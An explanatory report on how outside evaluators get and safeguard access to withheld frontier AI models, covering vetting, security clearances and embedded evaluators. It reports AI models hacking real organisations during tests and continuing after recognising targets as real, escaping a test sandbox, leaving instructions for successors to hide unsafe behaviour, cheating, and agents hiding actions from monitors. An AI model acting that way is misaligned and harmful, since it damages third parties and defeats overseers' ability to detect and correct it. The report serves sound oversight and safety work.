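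Many real organisations use the same cloud companies and login services, so their risks of compromise are not independent. In the extreme case, all 200 would depend on one supplier and could be compromised only through it. The yearly chance of any compromise would then be just 1%, but an attacker who broke into the supplier could reach all 200 at once.

The risk from outside teams should be compared with the risk from the developer's own staff. If a team of 25 has a 1% yearly risk of a compromised account, each person's risk is about 0.04%. At the same rate, a developer with 3,000 employees who have access would have a 70% chance each year of at least one compromised account. Two outside evaluation teams of 25 would raise that chance by less than one percentage point, while 200 such teams would raise it to 96% and increase the expected number of compromises from 1.2 to 3.2 a year.

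Giving access to a few evaluators therefore adds little to the developer's existing risk, but a large programme for defenders adds a lot. A compromised employee account can also be more serious than a compromised vetted user's account, because it may lead to source code, internal documents or even the weights, while most vetted users can only send queries. But a developer can monitor its own employees' devices more closely than those of 200 other organisations.

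### What a thief gets

Someone who steals an ordinary vetted account can query the model until the developer or the account's owner notices. The thief can get at most the account's daily token limit multiplied by the number of days before the account is closed. With a limit of 10 million tokens a day, that is 140 million tokens in two weeks, which is about how long the forum group had reportedly been using Mythos Preview when Bloomberg published its story.

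That is enough for one of AISI's 100-million-token attempts on its simulated company network. A criminal with a stolen account could therefore do real damage, or collect the model's answers to train another model (distillation). The criminal would not have the weights, and would lose access to the model when the account was closed.

An account with deeper access to a model is more valuable to a thief. A thief who could use a version without safeguards or a fine-tuning interface would face few refusals, and one who could read the model's activations might recover parts of the model.

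An evaluator's files may contain the model's raw reasoning, successful attacks on its safeguards, or a list of the dangerous tasks it can do. The developer cannot recall these files once they are stolen, although it can close a stolen account. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results.

A break-in at a cloud supplier could be worse than either. If the supplier runs the model, its machines hold the weights, and an intruder with an administrator's login might reach them. Hurel and colleagues rate stolen credentials and lingering access as high risks for computing infrastructure, where they consider unauthorised access hardest to detect and revoke.

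Insiders are hard to detect. An approved employee who copies answers for a rival logs in with her own password, from her own office, and may send the same prompts as her honest colleagues. Better login security would not stop her. Limits on what any one person can take away would help, and background checks might help too.

### Harm from badly isolated tests

Outside testing can also harm people who have nothing to do with the model. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests that used an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models ran without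 the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public versions.

In the most serious case, a model took credentials from a real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another case, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, but nobody noticed until late July. Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions either. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without authorisation (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another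 Cybersecurity Incident*).

The models' judgement was not a dependable safeguard. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

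Developers can make such mistakes on their own. An outside evaluator adds another set of machines to secure and a handover in which each side may assume the other has checked the connection. Careful configuration may not be enough either. Claude used a connection that was already open, but OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

This harm doesn't fit the usual idea of exposure, because nobody stole, copied or deliberately misused the model. It is also largely outside RUSI's framework, which focuses on people who exploit access and on security failures that expose the model. A developer could follow every recommendation about logins and still leave a test connected to the internet.

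The incidents also interrupted the work of researchers who had no connection to them. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review found the first suspicious runs, including evaluations that didn't involve the partner whose environment was at fault.

### Safeguards and their cost to researchers

Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for the technical controls, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the procedures and contract terms. The table combines their main proposals with Anthropic's lessons from the July incidents. The burden listed for each safeguard is an estimate of how it would affect a researcher's work.

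| Threat | Safeguards | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Physical security keys, alerts for unusual activity | Keys cost little, but false alarms can interrupt a test |
| Account left open | Automatic expiry, checks for dormant accounts | She needs new approval to repeat or extend her work |
| Insider who copies answers | Staff screening, session logs, limits on stored transcripts | The developer sees her methods, and others have less to check |
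| Weak security at an evaluator or its supplier | Security assessment before access, permissions limited to the task | Small groups may fail or wait, and unplanned experiments need approval |
| Leaked results | Secure storage, deletion at the end of the project | She cannot reanalyse the data later |
| Theft of weights | Secure enclaves, environments that block exports | She loses raw data, and each experiment takes longer |
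| Harm from a test | Checks of every network path, live monitoring, clear limits in the prompt | Set-up takes longer, and the test may be less realistic |

Expiry dates on accounts are among the measures that reduce risk most for the effort involved. Suppose each of 200 organisations needs its account for only four weeks a year. If a compromise is equally likely in any week, the chance of at least one compromise in a year falls from 87% to about 14%. This assumes that a stolen login stops working when the project ends, so the developer has to issue new credentials for the next one. The developer should also keep the model available for researchers to repeat their work later, or they may be unable to confirm a surprising result.

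Quotas are harder to set. If a theft were noticed in two days, a limit of one million tokens a day would restrict the thief to two million tokens instead of 140 million. But the same limit could stretch a single attempt on AISI's simulated network to more than three months. The developer could instead approve a large allowance for each planned test and investigate any use outside it.

Logs help catch thieves and dishonest insiders, but the developer can also read the evaluator's secret questions in them, and someone could steal the logs. Evaluators who don't want the developer to keep their questions could use something like Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these safeguards monitor business customers without retaining their data.

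Contract terms can affect a researcher's independence. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators report any dangerous capability to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and that they have a legal safe harbour. Early warning gives the developer time to act, but without the safe harbour an evaluator would have to report her most damaging finding to a company that could still sue her.

The hardest trade-off is whether to cut the test environment off from the internet, which protects people outside the test but makes it less realistic. Anthropic says the field needs to discuss how much risk that realism is worth. Clearer prompts can reduce the risk without making the test less realistic. Anthropic thinks its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems they were allowed to attack.

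## Security clearances as a way to vet outside researchers

A government uses police intelligence and the files of spy agencies to decide who gets a security clearance, which is permission to see state secrets. A developer cannot search these records when it vets an outsider. Several proposals would use clearances, or something close to them, to choose who may work on the most capable AI models.

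The United States has three levels of clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The level depends on how badly a leak would damage national security. Some Top Secret material is kept in "compartments" that each require separate permission. The Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own clearances, L and Q, which roughly match Secret and Top Secret.

### How a clearance works

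A researcher cannot apply for a clearance on her own. A government agency, or a company with a classified contract, has to sponsor her for a particular job that requires one. In the process RAND describes, she then completes a questionnaire and undergoes an initial screening and a background investigation before a decision is made.

An applicant fills out a questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators compare her answers with official records and, for Top Secret, interview her and people who know her. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. An official then weighs the findings under 13 guidelines, including ones on loyalty, foreign ties,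 past handling of secrets, and debts, addictions and similar problems that a foreign spy agency could exploit.

A security clearance only makes a researcher eligible to see secret information. Whoever holds the information must also decide that she has a "need to know" it for her work. She reads it on approved premises, where she may not bring her phone and the computers have no internet connection. Her employer needs its own clearance to run such premises, and officials check whether foreigners own or control the employer.

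Officials used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, in favour of continuous vetting. Software now regularly checks records and raises alerts about problems such as arrests and debts, but someone still has to follow up each alert. The number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from about 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

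Britain also requires a sponsor. Its main levels are Security Check, for people who regularly see Secret material, and Developed Vetting, for those who often work with Top Secret material unsupervised. Developed Vetting adds a detailed review of the person's finances and a long interview. The United States limits clearances to citizens, apart from rare, narrow permissions for foreigners with special expertise. Britain has no general citizenship requirement, although it reserves some posts for its own nationals. It usually expects five years' residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so that investigators have a history to examine.

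### Waiting times

An outside researcher would probably wait about as long as an employee of a defence contractor. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports DCSA's 2026 averages for contractors:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

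Government-wide figures look better, but they leave out the decision on whether to grant a clearance, which takes longer than the investigation for contractors. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* puts the average investigation from April to June 2026 at 57 days for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret, and 82 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, against targets of 15 and 45 days. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) adds that the government's averages include large numbers of military recruits.

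All of these numbers may be unreliable. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed for 2024 was inaccurate, a third of it by 20% or more, and that much of what agencies had told Congress and the public since 2020 understated the delays. The council's two reports for the same quarter of 2026 also give different times for the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations, 67 days in one and 60 in the other.

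### What the investigation misses

Background investigators study a person's past, so they may not discover a plan she has told nobody about, and they cannot foresee whether she will later change her mind. Even when they find a warning sign, it is possible that nobody will act on it.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed two lie-detector tests and paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Financial checks are meant to catch sudden wealth, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

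Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, had agreed to work for Cuba before she joined the agency in 1985. She spied out of conviction, so her finances revealed little. She memorised documents at her desk and typed them up at home, so bag searches could not have stopped her. The FBI arrested her in 2001.

Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he took a large archive from the National Security Agency and gave it to journalists in 2013. He objected to the surveillance programmes the documents described. His case is probably the closest to that of an AI safety researcher, who might sincerely believe the public should know what a withheld model can do.

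Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He had received a Top Secret clearance even though his school had suspended him over remarks about weapons and the local police had refused him a gun permit because of those remarks. His supervisors later caught him looking at intelligence he did not need, but they let him keep his access.

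Short-term staff can cause the same trouble. In 2022 a student on a placement at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, copied Top Secret data to his phone and took it home.

These cases show that vetting sometimes fails, but not how often, because nobody can count the spies who never applied or whom investigators turned away. Suppose 10,000 researchers apply for access to withheld models and ten of them intend to steal something. If vetting rejects six of those ten and 5% of everyone else, it turns away about 500 honest people. Four thieves remain among roughly 9,500 approved researchers, so the risk per person falls from 0.1% to about 0.04%. These numbers are invented, but whenever thieves are rare, even good vetting rejects far more honest people than thieves.

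### Why some want clearances for AI

Hurel and colleagues warn that state-sponsored groups may exploit outside evaluators' access. A government may already know that an applicant's friend works for a foreign spy agency, which a private background check would almost certainly miss.

Private employers also face legal limits on vetting. Most leading American AI companies are based in California, where job candidates can ask for a copy of any report an outside investigator writes about them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites testimony to the US Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to show a suspected spy what they had found. The article suggests the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting and give the company only a recommendation.

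*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) went furthest in applying clearances to outside researchers. It suggested requiring them for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models, because an audit that finds flaws may also reveal how to misuse the model. That reasoning is strongest for tests of weapons knowledge and much weaker for, say, a study of how a model flatters its users.

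Most later proposals concern the developers' own staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out five private vetting levels for laboratories that want to withstand the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues call these the strongest approximation of government clearances that companies could manage on their own. Investigators would interview staff at the two highest levels and their references. Only people at the top level could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. The paper leaves open whether any private vetting would be enough against such states.

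*AI Security Priorities* also recommends personnel vetting designed for sensitive AI work, but the experts it consulted did not rank this among their top ten priorities. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. It listed help with personnel vetting as one possible form of assistance. The memorandum does not extend clearances to independent researchers.

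### Who would be left out

Requiring US clearances would exclude a large part of the field. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of them are US citizens, so the share who could not get a clearance is smaller. But the requirement would affect a larger share of teams than of individuals. If 40% of researchers were not citizens, a randomly chosen team of three would include at least one noncitizen 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

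Just Security recommends graded vetting rather than a blanket ban. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official blacklists. People who query unreleased models would also answer questions about travel, business and other ties to countries of concern. The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a full clearance investigation. Nationality would still matter, because US export law restricts what companies may show citizens of some countries. US policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for weapons-related technical data, so a company might have to keep them out of some chemical, biological or nuclear tests.

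Clearances also take longer to obtain than laboratories take to release new models. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. At that pace, someone who applied for a Top Secret clearance when one model appeared would receive it after the laboratory had released about five more.

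Officials could avoid most of that delay by clearing researchers in advance. Within the Pentagon, a vetted worker can move to a new organisation at the same clearance level in about two days. The White House memorandum also orders the creation of a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help in a national security crisis. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) found that most American AI security experts work outside government, so such a reserve makes sense. But it would help only researchers whom officials had thought of beforehand, who are unlikely to include a graduate student with a new idea.

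### Publication and criticism

People with access to the most sensitive compartments agree to lifelong government review of what they write on related subjects. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings from it. A safety researcher under the same terms might have to submit every later paper on the model, even those that used only public facts. Developers' contracts also restrict publication, but usually only for a limited time.

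Requiring clearances would also give the government influence over who may criticise a model or the government's use of it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and left the merits of clearance decisions largely to the executive. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cyber-defence agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. If access to withheld models had depended on clearances, SentinelOne's staff could have lost access because of a dispute that didn't involve them.

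RUSI makes this objection more broadly, arguing that recent US measures move the question of who may use frontier models out of open politics and into national security. A company that chooses its own testers can be just as arbitrary, but a researcher it rejects can try another company, whereas being denied a clearance would shut the researcher out of every developer.

The law also limits what clearances can do, because US officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it does not own, produce or control a private company's model. Officials could use a contract to bring a particular test under classification, or Congress could pass a new law. Without either, a clearance would show the developer that the government trusts a researcher, but it would not oblige her to keep the company's information secret.

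### Nuclear tests by cleared staff

Information about nuclear weapon design is an exception, because US law treats it as secret no matter who produces it. A company therefore cannot easily test whether its model can output this information, since its staff may not be allowed to know the right answers.

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The testers were government specialists who already worked with nuclear secrets, so neither side had to wait for new clearances.

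After a year of tests, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear Safeguards for AI* explains that NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read. Anthropic used the list to build the filter and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA then checked the results.

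The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real use. It wrongly flagged some real conversations, such as ones about news from the Middle East.

This is good evidence that cleared specialists can find out things a developer could not and pass on a useful part of what they learn. It is weaker evidence that clearances would work for independent researchers studying a withheld model, because Claude 3 Sonnet was already on sale and the public has seen the filter's scores but not what the testers found. To make a withheld model available on cleared premises, the developer would also have to install a copy of the weights there or build a secure connection to its own servers. Clearances might therefore reduce the risk from the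 people given access but add another place to protect.

### Census data and dangerous pathogens

Outside researchers don't need a security clearance to study the US Census Bureau's confidential records about individuals and businesses. They submit a proposal for a project that must also benefit the Bureau. After a background check, they swear an oath to keep the data confidential for life and gain "Special Sworn Status". Breaking the oath is punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Foreign nationals can qualify if they have lived in the United States for three of the past five years.

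The researcher works in a secure data centre or over an approved connection, and the raw records stay with the Bureau. Before she takes any results away, staff check whether someone could use them to identify a person or a business. They do not judge whether her conclusions are flattering. A developer with a supervised room would handle activations in much the same way.

The oath has force because Congress made it a crime to disclose census data. A developer could put the same promise in a contract. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime, but a researcher who broke the promise through carelessness would usually face only a civil lawsuit.

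The US government uses a shorter check for people who work with dangerous pathogens such as the Ebola virus. The laboratory registers with the government, and the FBI compares each worker's name and fingerprints with its records. The law disqualifies people for reasons including serious criminal charges, illegal drug use and links to terrorism. It also bars citizens of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Approval lasts three years. For the most dangerous pathogens, the employer must also assess each worker's character and keep watching for worrying behaviour.

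The law fixes the grounds for rejection, so officials have little room to exclude a critic. But such a check would probably miss a spy with a clean record, since it involves no interviews with friends or colleagues. It can also miss other threats. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept working with anthrax for about six years after the attacks, and died before prosecutors could bring him to trial.

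### One team under each system

Suppose a three-person team at an American university wants to study evaluation awareness in a withheld model. The developer offers ten weeks of access to selected activations. The professor and the engineer are US citizens. The third member, who wrote the team's software for training probes, is an Indian citizen who has lived in the United States for four years.

| System | The two citizens | The Indian member | Likely wait | Control over publication |
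|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret clearance | Eligible with a sponsor | Almost certainly excluded | About eight months | Government review, possibly for life |
| Graded private vetting | Eligible | Eligible after questions about foreign ties | Up to the developer | Whatever the contract sets |
| Census-style sworn status | Eligible | Eligible after three years' residence | Often months | A check of results for protected data |
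| Pathogen-style check | Eligible | Eligible | Probably weeks | None from the check itself |

If the team needed clearances, it would miss the ten weeks. If each of the two citizens had an even chance of being cleared within 243 days, independently of the other, the chance that both were cleared by then would be one in four. Their university would also need cleared premises, and if the experiment was classified, their colleague could not help them repair his own software. In Britain, the colleague's four years of residence would fall short of the five usually required for a Security Check, though officials could make an exception.

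If he were Chinese, he could still pass the census and pathogen checks on the same terms. Graded vetting might admit him to this project because it has nothing to do with weapons, but the developer would have to check whether it needed an export licence.

A pathogen-style check of the people combined with a census-style check of the results would fit this team best. All three could take part, and the developer would still control what left its servers. This approach would give up the government's knowledge of foreign spies, but that matters less when researchers receive a few activations than when they could take the weights. If the team wanted to test the model on nuclear weapon design, the two citizens would need clearances and their colleague could not join that part of the work.

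## Outside evaluators working inside the developer

An outsider who passes a developer's vetting may still see only the finished model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside assessors work inside their companies, with access to internal models, records and staff. The industry calls them embedded evaluators.

### The case for moving inside

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model's final version shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. A model can do this while only the developer's staff are using it. It might start a copy of itself outside the company's control, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which arose well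 before outsiders normally test a model.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator with access only to the finished model might catch it hiding an error, but could hardly find out when the behaviour began or which part of the training had rewarded it.

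The danger also depends on the company's procedures. Good monitoring software may not cover every place where the model runs, or staff may ignore its alerts. Apollo cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 on this point. That month METR also found that a risk section written by Anthropic did not support its own conclusion. An outsider can spot a weak argument by reading it, but needs the underlying records to check whether the conclusion is still true.

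Apollo's last reason is evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently. Records of everyday work inside the company avoid much of this problem because they show what the model did when nobody had set up a test.

All of this applies more strongly to a withheld model. If the developer never plans to release it, there may be no pre-release test, and the model is used only internally.

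Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the outcome. A test of the final model can also reveal bad behavior that survives training, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol did when it found cheating. But Apollo is right that such a test can't prevent harm that happens before it.

Apollo Research concedes that a developer's staff know the training run far better than outsiders can. It still favors using outsiders because detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and because one specialist group can apply what it learns at several developers. An outsider can also read secret training material and publish only a conclusion, which gives the public some reason to believe the developer without revealing how it trains its models.

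### The first visits

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how little outside evaluators can do in a short visit. OpenAI first invited two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit for two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three evaluators had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

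METR and Redwood Research also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The researchers found, among other things, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Evaluators who could only query a model from outside probably could not have found this.

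OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers could not judge how much was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Pledges and an accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access".

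Later that month, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and commits the companies to less than Altman had promised, since a company could meet that wording without giving the auditor a desk or a login.

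Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in late September that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if nobody acted on their findings. Apollo wanted evaluators to try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

Publication was the hardest term to agree on. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a developer trains its model in a way that rewards deception, the training method is valuable to rivals, and the public would also want to know about it.

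### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, as part of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact parts of the text and they can publicly challenge the redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights, plus access much like an employee's.

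METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can redact only customer data, legally privileged information and details of the model's architecture. According to Reuters, METR isn't supposed to see those things anyway, so there should be little to redact if both sides keep to the terms. Withholding the architecture protects an important trade secret, but it probably rules out most research on the model's activations, because that research requires at least an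 outline of the model's layers. The arrangement is therefore better suited to investigating how Anthropic's models and staff behave than to studying how the models work internally.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Until then, Anthropic could in principle block a review it disliked.

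### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate task and separate terms.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), breaks this into four claims for Apollo to check: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

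These claims are easier to refute than to confirm. One clear case in the records would disprove the claim about internal use, while months of searching without finding one would only make the claim more likely. Because Apollo works from agreed claims, it also has no mandate to pursue problems they don't cover.

METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. METR can query versions of the model saved during the run and read recorded attempts and monitoring records. It chooses what to investigate, but only within that run. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

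Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is to assess how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, a period that includes Christmas. Transluce may also use some of its own tools and tests on the models.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse model internals to monitor training runs and correct faults. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an assessment, and the project's description supports him. Of the four projects, this is the only one that centres on the model's internals, and it serves the public least directly.

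The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they can see | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Relevant code and data, training results with reasoning and rewards, answers from checkpoints | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
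| What the developer may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, architecture | Information that is infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access, case by case |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
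| What the developer may redact | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR takes part in both schemes. At Anthropic it can investigate the company's risks generally, while at OpenAI it can examine only one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

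### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from them, but not simply because a finding makes it look bad. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what OpenAI's staff tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for two days during a training run. Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone. It can ask OpenAI to formally attest that the statement is true, or look for its own proof, such as a gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo finds no proof, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

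This rule has some merit, because engineers misremember things and a casual remark is poor evidence for a serious accusation. But Apollo can look for proof only in the records OpenAI has agreed to show it, so the rule works fairly only if that access is broad.

Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, and will say publicly what extra access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

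The most important of Transluce's terms for withheld models is a limit on publication. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about it. If that model turned out to deceive its users more than the released ones do, the committee would learn this but the public would not. Such access can still make a withheld model safer, because OpenAI can act on the findings. However, other researchers cannot build on them, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI did act.

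### Objections and replies

Many safety researchers complained that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly.

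OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and the company says it is sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. That claim seems fair for Apollo, which gets source code and the rewards from training runs. But the complaint about the promise is correct, because Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not yet settled.

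ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the scheme to the White House accord. By that lower standard, OpenAI has probably done what it said it would. Mowshowitz took the company's silence about Altman's promise as a sign that it was backing away from the promise, though he hoped he was wrong.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs had a different complaint about Anthropic's scheme. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag for its article *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared METR to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, and Krell answered that banks get whole teams of them, with decades of practice. Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR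 lacks, because METR depends on an agreement that Anthropic chose to sign.

Anthropic searched 141,006 hacking-test runs for break-ins and found them in six. If six people each read 50 transcripts every working day for four months, they would get through about 25,500. If they picked those at random, they would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one of the six runs with break-ins. At ten transcripts each a day, which is more realistic for long ones, the chance falls to about 20%.

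Instead of picking at random, evaluators can start with whatever the monitors flagged, follow up a remark from an engineer, or have AI agents do the first reading, although those agents proved unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation. Six people can find serious problems this way, and two were enough to find the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. But they cannot show that the parts they never reached are sound. Krell would still rather have the six than not, and wants the number to grow as models become more capable.

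### Who pays and who chooses

Most of these evaluators take no money from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and tokens. Transluce works at OpenAI on the same basis, and OpenAI covers the computing costs, devices and workspace.

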